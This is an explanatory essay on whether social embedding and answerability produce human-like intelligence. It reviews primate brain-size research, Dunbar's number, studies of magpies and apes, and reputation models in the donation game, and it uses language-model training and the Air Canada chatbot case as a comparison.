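# Social embedding and answerability as sources of human-like intelligence

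## What the claim says and how it can be tested

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, intelligence in humans, and perhaps in other animals, evolved largely to cope with life in a group. Other members watch, remember and respond, and dealing with them may take more thought than finding food or making tools. Related views in developmental psychology and philosophy are that children need such responses to think and speak well, or that nobody really asserts anything unless others can hold them to it. For most of their history, these ideas concerned primates and people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now provide another test because they produce fluent and often tactful text without having grown up among anyone.

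Suppose a woman has to fly to a funeral at short notice. A colleague tells her, without hedging, that the airline will refund part of the fare if she applies after the trip. She buys the ticket and later applies, but the airline refuses. The colleague's reputation is now at stake. She will check what he tells her next time, or ask someone else, and she may tell the rest of the office what happened. He probably owes her an explanation, and he would be wise to look up the policy before giving such advice again.

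Air Canada's chatbot once made much the same mistake. A man named Moffatt relied on what it told him about bereavement fares, then learned that the airline did not accept such claims after travel. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, but he still got no refund and took the matter to a tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and rejected the argument, in reasons quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024). The airline had to pay $812.02, as Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports. The chatbot itself lost nothing, because it had no money and no standing with Moffatt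 to lose.

The colleague is *socially embedded*: he lives among others who know him, depend on him and will meet him again. He is also *answerable*. Others can demand reasons and amends for what he said or did, and he loses something if he fails to give them. A *sanction* is any worse treatment that follows a breach, including avoidance and gossip as well as punishment. *Reputation* is what others believe about someone based on past conduct and use to decide how to treat them. A *social norm* is a shared expectation about how to behave, and people are inclined to sanction those who breach it. That inclination separates norms from mere conventions. Browning and LeCun rely on this difference in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, where they argue that chatbots loosely conform to our norms but are not bound by them.

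### Four links and four abilities

A social consequence has four linked parts. The actor is identifiable over time, as when the man who gave the advice on Friday sits at the same desk on Monday. Others observe what he did and remember it. They change how they treat him. He then changes his later behaviour as a result. If he had given the advice anonymously, or could not learn from being treated coldly, the consequence would not improve his advice.

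In experiments on advice, people remember bad advice and treat the adviser differently afterwards, much as the office does. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues gave participants the same advice from two advisers, one confident and one hesitant. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser. Once the advice proved misguided, they trusted the hesitant adviser more, although both had been equally wrong. They also lost more trust in an adviser they had followed for confidence than in one they had followed for competence. The researchers propose that a speaker who expresses confidence accepts a penalty if the message turns out to be unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it.

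But people also judge a speaker by the evidence behind the claim. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe a witness who confidently names the wrong passenger in a car because the right one has an identical twin, and another who names the right passenger by a lucky guess. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be right. So the office might well forgive the colleague if he had read the airline's policy the week before it changed. Answerability therefore adds something to a reputation based only on how often a speaker is right or wrong, because a good reason can cancel the penalty for an error.

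The weak step in the chain is the actor's own change of behaviour. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* observes that frequent feedback ought to correct people's excessive certainty, yet that certainty is robust enough to suggest that the correction is incomplete. Social stakes can even make people exaggerate their confidence. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* reports an experiment in which participants advised a client about which urn held a coin, using a grid of black and white squares as evidence. The client could choose them as advisers or ignore them. Participants expressed more confidence than the grid justified, and they overstated it more when the client was ignoring them. The colleague may have sounded sure for the same reason, to gain influence. Having a reputation at stake therefore doesn't guarantee honest confidence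 by itself.

*Social calibration* is a label for four abilities that social consequences might produce:

- predicting what others find appropriate
- acting on that prediction when it costs something
- matching stated confidence to accuracy, so that of the claims someone calls 70 per cent likely about 70 per cent come true
- adjusting after feedback

A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. The colleague may know that he ought to say "I'm not sure" but keep quiet about his doubts because admitting them looks weak. He can predict what is expected of him but isn't willing to accept the consequences of doing it. And people who state their confidence badly may still learn from a result. In a 2025 study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and chatbots both expected to do better than they did on questions and an image-guessing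 game, but only the people appeared able to adjust afterwards. Trent Cash, one of the researchers, said that people who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically then estimate about 16. Newer chatbots have since been released, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows why the abilities should be scored separately. No one in the study sanctioned wrong estimates, so the people were adjusting to their experience of the task, which is easier than adjusting to other people's displeasure.

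*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes prompting a language model to state its confidence in words or percentages from inferring its uncertainty from outside. When asked to rate their confidence, both humans and language models give ratings that exceed their accuracy, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*. Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, also found that people generally overestimate how accurate a model's answers are, as summarised in Tech Xplore's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025). With a human colleague, people at least have a chance to learn over years of acquaintance how much to discount stated confidence.

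The lists of links and abilities are working definitions rather than established scales. They are meant to let us ask the same questions about monkeys, five-year-olds and chatbots.

### Where the idea comes from

Before the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to meet physical challenges, such as getting at food and noticing danger, and that complex societies were a by-product. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes the few who disagreed. One was Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in Madagascar. In a 1966 paper in *Science*, she proposed that primates' social behaviour mattered as much to the development of intelligence as tool making and hunting, according to The Scientist's *Esteemed primatologist dies*. Her lemurs were highly social but seemed hopeless with objects. If such animals could maintain a rich society, intelligence did not have to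 come first, and social life might have led to intelligence.

Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made a similar case, and learned of Jolly's paper only afterwards. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) starts from the puzzle that apes reason impressively in the laboratory, yet he knew of no case from the field in which an ape had used that full capacity on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains seemed to lead the simplest lives of any animal in the forest. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying one another. A human researcher who tried it had to learn the same way, from an experienced chimpanzee.

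Humphrey's answer was that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together". He illustrated this with Robinson Crusoe, whose life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. Each move one makes towards a companion invites several possible replies, each of which calls for a further move. A social animal therefore has to plan along a branching tree, like a chess player, using evidence that keeps changing, partly because of its own actions. Because the rivals all belong to one breeding community, any heritable gain in cunning spreads and raises the standard for everyone, a process Humphrey called a ratchet.

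This argument supports social embedding better than it supports answerability. A chess opponent reacts to the move on the board and need not remember last year's game, whereas reputation depends on remembering how particular individuals behaved. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes anonymous interaction, which depends only on who happens to be near, from relationships in which it matters who the other individual is. Answerability requires more than reputation does, because individuals must also respond to demands for reasons. Humphrey's idea came from watching caged laboratory monkeys pester, groom and mock-fight one another, which they did without having to justify themselves.

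He also acknowledged that most of the evidence was anecdotal. Wolves seemed less intelligent than their social lives would predict, and the solitary orang-utans seemed more intelligent. He wanted a laboratory test of social skill and suggested that a computer-controlled "social robot" might serve as the partner. Decades of work on brains and group sizes have not settled the question, and *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* still describes the relationship between animals' social lives and their cognitive abilities as unclear.

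### Three claims that are easy to run together

Jolly and Humphrey made an *evolutionary* claim, that the demands of social life drove the growth of intelligence in our ancestors. A *developmental* claim is that each child needs social consequences to acquire the abilities in question. A *constitutive* claim is that being answerable is part of what understanding and asserting are, so that if nobody can hold a speaker to a statement, the speaker has not fully made it, whatever words they used. Browning and LeCun make all three claims in one essay. They write that human thought and speech result from our sociality, that children undergo a long emotional training in shame and anger, and that chatbots are not using language as we do even when they produce the same sentences. Each of these claims may be true, but none follows from the others.

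Byrne points out that grooming useful allies and repairing friendships after a fight are typical of whole species, so genes probably channel them strongly. If the evolutionary claim is right, social consequences shaped this behaviour over generations, and an individual monkey may need rather few of them to develop it. Children, by contrast, need other people to teach them to read, but writing is much too recent to have driven the evolution of the human brain. The constitutive claim applies whatever a being's history. If it is right, a being that came into existence this morning with every human ability would still assert nothing until others could hold it to its words.

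The same evidence can also fit more than one claim. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a comparison by Herrmann and colleagues, in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and much better on social ones. The children's advantage could reflect an inherited human adaptation to social life, but it could also reflect two and a half years of people responding to what they did.

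These claims need different tests. Comparisons across species bear on the evolutionary claim. Experiments that vary whether a child is being observed can only partly test the developmental claim. They can show that children respond to an audience, but it would be unethical to raise a child without one to see what fails to develop. The constitutive claim depends on argument about what we mean by an assertion, and cases in which no one is answerable for the words can inform that argument.

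The origin of an ability does not show that nothing else could produce it. Byrne, who helped make the social hypothesis famous, concludes that it cannot fully explain animal intelligence, partly because learning and problem-solving vary even among animals with almost no social life. Ravens achieve results like those of great apes with a bird's brain, but they are social too, so they are better evidence that such abilities can arise in a second lineage than that they can arise without social life. Even if every human develops tact through fear of losing friends, a machine might acquire it in some other way.

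### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In *pretraining*, the model predicts passages from a vast body of human writing, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly to make the text that actually came next more likely. In *preference training*, the model generates answers, human raters, or a second model trained to predict their ratings, score them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also train models on tasks such as mathematics and code, where an automatic test can score the answers. In *deployment*, the public uses the model, normally with its weights fixed.

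Pretraining seems to lack identity, observation and changed treatment. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the data "exogenous" to the model. Other people wrote them beforehand, and nothing the model outputs changes how anyone treats it. The weights change only in response to errors in predicting the next word. But the people who wrote the text were socially embedded. They apologised, hedged, scolded and kept things to themselves while others watched, and the text carries traces of this. A model could therefore learn from the results of social consequences without facing any itself. If it predicts norms well, that would show that a learner can pick them up without being sanctioned, but not that the norms could have arisen without sanctions.

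Preference training comes closer to answerability, since someone observes the answer and later behaviour changes as a result. But it seems to lack the intermediate step in which an identifiable speaker with a track record finds that people treat it differently. A rater judges an answer and moves on without treating the model differently, and the score is used directly to adjust the weights. Perhaps a score can serve the same function as a social sanction. Browning and LeCun doubted it, on the grounds that there are too many ways of saying the wrong thing for programmers to anticipate. But they were writing about the first chatbots in Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, and their prediction can be tested on later systems.

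In deployment, users know the product by name, remember its mistakes and may stop relying on it, but none of this changes the model's weights. Within a conversation, a complaint can change the next answer because it becomes part of the text the model is continuing. That effect ends with the conversation unless the product stores notes or the developer retrains the model. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update its chatbot. Whether or not the chatbot was a language model, any correction had to go through employees of the company, which had money and a reputation to lose.

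## Primate brains, group size and the rival explanations

The *social brain hypothesis* is the idea that the demands of group life drove the growth of intelligence. If it is right, species that live in larger or more complicated groups should have evolved larger brains. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar gave it a measurable form in 1992, and much of the later research on the hypothesis has extended his comparison of primate species or tried to overturn it.

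González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, sort the competing explanations into three families. In ecological hypotheses, the hard part of life is finding, storing and processing food. In social hypotheses, it is dealing with other animals, which in the competitive version, *Machiavellian intelligence*, means manipulating rivals, avoiding manipulation and forming alliances. In cultural hypotheses, it is learning from others and teaching them, especially once a group has built up knowledge worth passing on.

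The Machiavellian and cultural intelligence hypotheses both attribute intelligence to social life, but they differ in whether animals must track and respond to one another's conduct. An ape in an alliance has to remember who helped it and who didn't, and treat them accordingly. To learn termite fishing by watching its mother, an ape needs her to tolerate it, but nobody has to keep track of its conduct. Evidence that brains grew because of social life is therefore not necessarily evidence that they grew because of reputation or sanctions.

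### How Dunbar arrived at 150

In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, Dunbar compared 38 genera by their *neocortex ratio*, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The neocortex is involved in information processing, memory and learning. Average group size rose with the ratio, while ecological variables such as the share of fruit in the diet showed no such relationship. Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can monitor at once.

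The human figure comes from extending the same line. In Dunbar's *Coevolution of neocortical size, group size and language in humans*, which first appeared in 1993, the equation is:

log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a predicted group size of 147.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 231. Most people round this to 150 and call it Dunbar's number. Humans lie well beyond the primates Dunbar used to fit the line, as he acknowledged. The line is also steep, so overstating the ratio by 10 per cent raises the predicted group size by almost 40 per cent.

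The Swedish Tax Authority reorganised its offices to keep them below 150 people, in line with Dunbar's number. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, later repeated Dunbar's analysis with more species and with methods that account for common ancestry. One family of methods gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109 people, and another gave 16 to 42. The analysis they consider the best test of Dunbar's idea gave 69, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 292. They also note that the regression estimates an average, whereas a cognitive limit ought to be an upper bound.

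Dunbar still defends the figure. He argues that primates form several distinct grades, each with its own relationship between brain and group size. *Neocortex size and social network size in primates*, by Kudo and Dunbar, found as many as four when comparing neocortex size with the size of grooming cliques. If that is right, a single line fitted to all primates could easily be too shallow and predict too small a human group. He can also point to people's actual networks. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* gives an overall average of about 154 from sources including Christmas-card lists, phone records, wedding guests and Facebook friends.

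The grades may well be real, but they leave fewer species on each line, and researchers have to choose which line humans belong on. The averages in the list of human networks range from 78 to 250, so they would also have looked like decent support for 120 or 180. The number 150 is probably not worth defending as a limit set by the brain. The evolutionary claim never depended on that number, but it does require the correlation among the other primates to hold up and Dunbar's interpretation of it to be correct.

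### Fruit against company

Alex DeCasien began her doctorate convinced by Dunbar's graphs. Then she noticed two earlier studies with conflicting results about which primates had the largest brains for their size. One found that monogamous species did, and the other found that it was species in which several males and several females live and mate together. As she recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the researchers in both cases claimed support for the social brain hypothesis, because they treated whichever social system went with the largest brains as the most complex.

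In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) report that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters after controlling for body size and ancestry. Group size, mating system and other social measures did not improve the prediction of brain size. The study compared more than 140 species, while older ones had used at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*.

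DeCasien offers two reasons why fruit might matter. It is patchy in space and time and often has a tough skin, so an animal needs some intelligence to get it. It is also rich food, and a large brain needs a lot of energy. Only the first reason is really a rival to the social hypothesis. The second explains how fruit could supply the energy for a large brain but not what the brain is for, which could still be social life.

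Other researchers soon got different answers from similar data. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tested every combination of six popular predictors of brain size on the same 40 species, always controlling for body weight. Each predictor appeared in 32 combinations. The table shows how often the two main rival predictors were statistically significant.

| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
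|---|---|---|
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

So researchers who measure the neocortex, as Dunbar did, tend to find that its size is related to group size, while those who measure the whole brain, as DeCasien did, tend to find a relationship with fruit-eating. The neocortex is arguably the fairer test of a hypothesis about keeping track of relationships, but nobody has shown that only the neocortex does this. Wartel and colleagues also reran DeCasien's analysis. Fruit-eating was no longer significant when they updated the data on diet and other predictors, and group size became significant when they used a different set of brain measurements. Body size alone accounts for more than 90 per cent of the differences in brain size between primates, which leaves little for any hypothesis to explain.

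The choice of species also matters. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports that an apparent link between sociality and brain size in carnivores disappeared once researchers left out the dog family. The study found no link with whole-brain size either, but it did find one with the size of the cerebrum, the part that includes the neocortex.

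Shared ancestry can also make the evidence for the social brain hypothesis look stronger than it is. Suppose an ancient monkey with a large brain and a large group left twenty descendant species that kept both. A simple regression would count them as twenty confirmations of the hypothesis, although the combination evolved only once. The usual correction models brain size as changing at random along the family tree, so that close relatives are expected to have similar brain sizes. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, object that this correction assumes instant adaptation, so that a species that began eating leaves very recently in evolutionary terms would already have a leaf-eater's brain.

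In the alternative model, brain size *y* moves towards an optimum *θ* that depends on how the species lives. Leaving aside random variation and the direct effect of body size, the change is d*y* = −*α*(*y* − *θ*)d*t*, so a species covers half the distance to its optimum in ln 2/*α*. Across primates as a whole, this half-life was estimated to be longer than the 73 million years covered by the family tree, so many species are probably still far from their optimal brain size.

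The model, fitted to 128 species, partly supports both sides. It predicts that relative brain size roughly triples when a lineage moves from a system in which a male mates with females scattered across his range to one in which several males and females mate within a group. In species with the group system, switching to a diet of leaves nearly halves expected relative brain size. Both figures assume that a lineage keeps its new habits for the full 73 million years, so they don't describe any living monkey. Group size had a slightly negative effect, apparently because of lemurs and their relatives. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

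More recent comparisons also tend to find a mixture of social and foraging influences. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* reports that greater daily travel distance, a proxy for how hard it is to find food, was associated with larger brains on every measure. Population density, the social proxy, was about as strongly associated with the size of one prefrontal region, but its association with the size of another was not statistically significant.

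Social life probably influenced primate brains, but the comparative evidence is too unstable to show that it was the main cause. Group size is also a crude measure of social consequences, because it indicates how many animals could be watching but not whether they remember what they see or treat an offender differently.

### A simulated human brain

González-Forero and Gardner tried to avoid correlations altogether by building a mathematical model of how a brain evolves. Their simulated population consists of females who divide their energy between growing brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The model uses measured values for the energy that brain tissue requires. This tissue lets a female learn and remember skills, which she uses to get more energy. How females divide their energy at each age evolves.

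She can face four kinds of challenge: working alone against nature, working with a partner against nature, competing against another individual, or joining a partner to compete against another pair. The researchers tried the possible mixtures of these challenges to see which produced adults with the brain and body size of *Homo sapiens*. The closest match came from a mixture of 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative challenges and 10 per cent competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals.

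These numbers are shares of the problems that the simulated females faced, not shares of the increase in brain size, although The Scientist's *What made human brains so big* reported that environmental challenges accounted for about 60 per cent of the increase. In the human scenario, ecological problems enlarge the brain and social ones shrink it, so the social contribution to the increase would be negative.

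In the model, cooperation shrinks the brain because a female can rely on her partner's skills and save the energy her own would require. Competition does start arms races of the kind Humphrey imagined, but the brain's energy needs limit them, whereas his account includes no such limit. Against large-brained opponents, food becomes so hard to win that a female does better to stop investing in growth and reproduce early. The arms race then collapses or repeats in cycles.

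In Medical Xpress' *Can simulating evolution on a computer explain our enormous brains?* (2018), Dunbar said of the model that "you get out what you put in". He objected that it treats sociality as cooperation when the real problem is coordination. Susanne Shultz, who has worked with him on the social brain, thought the results fitted a "socio-ecological" brain better than an ecological one.

Dunbar's complaint has some force, because the model leaves out most of what the social hypotheses are about. It treats partners as stores of skill with no history, so a female who relies on others' competence doesn't get a reputation for it. Adding reputation might weaken the incentive to grow a smaller brain and rely on others, since partners could avoid anyone who did. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, concedes that the model omits relationship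 management, but replies that it produced human-sized brains anyway. If one accepts the model's assumptions, this shows that reputation wasn't *necessary* for a large brain, but not whether our ancestors' brains evolved without it.

The ecological explanation may also depend on social learning. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains appeared only when learning more skills kept bringing substantial benefits as the young grew up, which they suggest could happen if there was plenty to learn from other people. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, made that idea central to their own model, in which brains expand because they store and manage knowledge. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, offer some support. They compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild,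 with the more solitary Bornean ones, using zoo animals so that both had similar surroundings, and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better. If culture supplied the benefits that large brains required, social embedding mattered a great deal, but because it gave learners access to teachers and people to imitate rather than because it exposed them to sanctions.

The later paper, *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), follows simulated brains as they evolve from the size of those of australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of our ancestors, to modern human size. Selection in the model favours more mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility, and never directly favours a larger brain. The brain grows because a hard environment and rich learning tie the two together during development. The paper therefore describes the human brain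 as a possible by-product.

The model holds survival constant and makes fertility proportional to follicle mass, so a brain can affect fitness only by bringing in energy that helps other tissue grow. A clever female still has more offspring, so the brain matters in the model. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe these assumptions as strong simplifications that later models can relax, and they want several mechanistic models compared on the same fossil and growth data. A model in which partners remember each other would be a good candidate.

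### The same species in different groups

Comparing members of one species removes the problem of ancestry. It also moves the test from the evolutionary claim towards the developmental one.

In 2011 Sallet and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 rhesus macaques that had lived in groups of different sizes in a research facility. Each monkey had between one and seven companions, a number determined by the needs of other experiments, according to *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques*. Monkeys from larger groups had more grey matter in part of the temporal lobe and in areas of the prefrontal cortex. *Status and the Brain* reports that activity in the two regions was also more closely coupled in these monkeys.

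The monkeys did not choose their companions, so it is hard to argue that big-brained monkeys sought out more company. This makes the study much closer to an experiment than anything in the cross-species literature, although staff did not assign the animals at random for this purpose. Larger groups also have longer dominance hierarchies, which could be responsible instead of the number of companions. The later macaque study found no significant correlation between rank and network size in its sample, which slightly weakens that explanation. *Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society* found that the number of social partners predicted the volume of part of the same temporal region in macaques living outdoors, with rank taken into account. These findings do not show that any of the monkeys' abilities improved.

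The evidence on performance comes from birds. Ashton and colleagues (2018) tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. The magpies had to go round a barrier to reach food, learn which colour marked a reward, relearn when the colours switched, and remember which of ten wells held food. Birds from larger groups did better, and a bird that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports that food intake, body size and fear of new objects did not explain the difference. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, asks whether the common factor is intelligence or motivation, since a more motivated bird might do better on all four tests.

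The macaque study is stronger in one respect, because nobody assigned the magpies to their groups. In *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, group size did not predict performance 100 or 200 days after the young left the nest, but it did at 300 days, which suggests that the link develops as the birds grow up. The number of birds that had been aggressive towards a fledgling was a better predictor than group size, and fledglings with more aggressors performed better. Among older birds, *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* found better learning in those that received aggression more often, but worse learning in those that had aggressive encounters with more group members.

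The magpie evidence is the best evidence of sanctions in the animal studies, but it is weak. A magpie may attack a neighbour because the neighbour is small and near the food. To count as a sanction, the attack would have to follow something the victim did, and no one has shown that it does. All four tasks were also non-social, so at best the magpie results show that group life improves learning in general.

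### Apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the 16 tasks of the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half. On the physical tasks, which covered topics such as space, quantity and cause, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68 per cent of the time and orang-utans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74 per cent of the time and both ape species about 35 per cent.

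If humans were simply cleverer apes, the children should have been ahead on everything. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the researchers therefore counted the result against a general-intelligence account. They favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another and later use them to acquire their other skills.

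However, the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not. *Age, adrenal steroids, and cognitive functioning in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes a modified version of the battery in which one social task depends on whether a chimpanzee adjusts its signals to a human experimenter's attention. The chimpanzees' good scores on the physical tasks suggest that working with humans didn't confuse or frighten them in general. But an animal can find a hidden reward without understanding the person who hid it, so working with another species could still have lowered their scores on the social tasks alone. The reverse experiment, in which a child has to read a chimpanzee's signals, would be hard to run.

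Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as the apes, whose brains are much larger. Either larger brains bring little advantage on such problems, or the battery is too coarse to detect the advantage. If it is too coarse, only large differences between species, such as the gap between apes and children, are informative.

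The social tasks test whether an animal can follow another's attention or communicate with it. None of the 16 tasks gave a two-year-old a reason to care what the experimenter thought of her, and she may do very well on the social ones without yet caring.

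## The donation game: how reputation can sustain cooperation among strangers

Evolutionary theorists study reputation with the *donation game*, in which only reputation could make helping worthwhile. A donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, and the two never meet again. A population in which everyone helps does better than one in which nobody does, but any single donor does better by refusing, because the recipient can't return the favour or retaliate.

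That rules out *direct reciprocity*, in which I help you because you helped me, but leaves *indirect reciprocity*, in which I help you because you are known to help others. A donor's reward must come from a third person who saw or heard about what she did.

### How much people need to know

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) compares two kinds of player. Defectors never help. Cooperators help everyone except people they know to be defectors, and *q* is the chance that a player knows a given partner's reputation. Suppose that in each meeting both players get a turn as donor. Two cooperators then earn *b* − *c* each. A defector who meets a cooperator receives help only if the cooperator doesn't know about him, so he earns *b*(1 − *q*) on average. When nearly everyone is a cooperator, nearly every meeting is with one, and a few defectors can't spread as long as

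*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each cooperator earns 2 per meeting. A defector earns the same if cooperators know a third of their partners' reputations. If they know half, a defector earns 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, less than a cooperator. If they know only a fifth, a defector earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and defection spreads.

Nowak derives the same condition for direct reciprocity, with the chance of meeting the same partner again in place of *q*. So cooperation can be sustained even when you are unlikely to meet your last partner again, provided your next partner is likely to have heard about you.

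The condition protects cooperation that already exists, but it doesn't explain how cooperation got started. A lone cooperator among defectors loses *c* whenever she fails to recognise one, and gains nothing in return. Combining the payoffs shows that cooperators do better than defectors only once their share of the population exceeds *c*(1 − *q*)/[*q*(*b* − *c*)]. With the same *b* and *c* and *q* = 0.5, cooperators must make up more than half the population. At *q* = 0.9, about 6 per cent is enough.

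The last of the four links in a social consequence works unusually in this game. Donors remember what others did and treat them accordingly, but a defector who is refused help learns nothing from it. He keeps defecting and leaves fewer offspring or imitators. Selection changes the population's behaviour without any individual changing their own, so the model bears on the evolutionary claim but very little on the developmental one.

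### Why a simple tally fails

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled reputation in about the simplest way possible. Every player has an *image score*, which starts at zero, rises by one point when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player also inherits a number *k*, and helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. One simulation began with 100 players with random values of *k*. Each took part in two or three interactions per generation, and a helper gave up a tenth of what the recipient gained. After 166 generations, every player had *k* = 0, so they helped anyone whose score wasn't negative, including newcomers.

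When Nowak and Sigmund added mutations, cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. When nearly everyone cooperates, players who help indiscriminately do about as well as players who check scores, so the indiscriminate helpers can become more common by chance. Defectors then exploit them until stricter players take over again.

A worse problem arises when someone refuses a defector. Suppose Ruth meets Carl, who never helps anybody. Refusing him saves her 1 but also lowers her score by a point. If the next donor refuses her because of that lower score, she loses 3. She would do better to help Carl, but if everyone does the same, defectors keep receiving help. Mistakes add to the problem, because one accidental refusal gives the next donor a reason to refuse, which lowers that donor's score too. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, conclude that image scoring cannot sustain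 indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

Nowak's inequality avoids this problem by assumption. His cooperators refuse to help known defectors but still help one another every time, as if everyone could tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. The inequality applies only if players have some way to tell the two apart.

### Judging a refusal by who was refused

An *assessment rule* specifies how onlookers should judge a donor. Game theorists often call it a social norm, though it covers only how an act is judged and any treatment that follows. The obvious fix for image scoring is *standing*, under which refusing to help damages the donor's reputation only if the recipient's reputation was good. *Stern judging*, which Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) propose in *Stern-Judging*, also condemns anyone who helps a recipient with a bad reputation. The table shows the donor's reputation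 after each kind of act.

| Rule | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Under either of the last two rules, Ruth can refuse Carl and keep her good name.

The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule of this type that works. An onlooker may consider what the donor did, the donor's previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. Each has two possible values, which makes eight situations. An assessment rule labels the donor good or bad in each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A donor also needs one of 2⁴ = 16 action rules, which determine whether she helps, given her own reputation and the recipient's. According to *Local reputation, local selection,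 and the leading eight norms*, only eight of the 4,096 combinations sustained cooperation and kept out both defectors and rare mutants playing any other strategy. These *leading eight* worked even when players made mistakes and when the recipient gained only slightly more than the donor gave up.

The eight include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring. Under all eight, helping good people counts as good and refusing them counts as bad. All eight also imply that a good donor should refuse a bad recipient, but they differ on some acts towards bad recipients, such as whether it is wrong to help one. The result is appealing because requiring only that cooperation survive leads to something close to the everyday distinction between meanness and deserved punishment.

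The rules don't require much memory. An image scorer only has to see what a donor does and keep a tally. Someone who applies standing also has to know the recipient's reputation at the time, and the most demanding rules require the donor's earlier reputation as well. Even so, storing one good-or-bad label for each of 150 acquaintances takes only 150 bits.

Reputation labels take so little effort to use only because everyone shares them. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework as one in which a central authority watches everyone and assigns reputations. A village has no such authority, and people who watched the same quarrel may disagree about who was in the wrong.

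### When people disagree about who is bad

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated the game without the authority. Each player kept a private list of who was good and who was bad, saw 90 per cent of the interactions between other players, and misread 5 per cent of those. Players could follow one of the leading eight, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy players who were earning more. The benefit of helping was five times the cost, so *q* was far above *c*/*b*.

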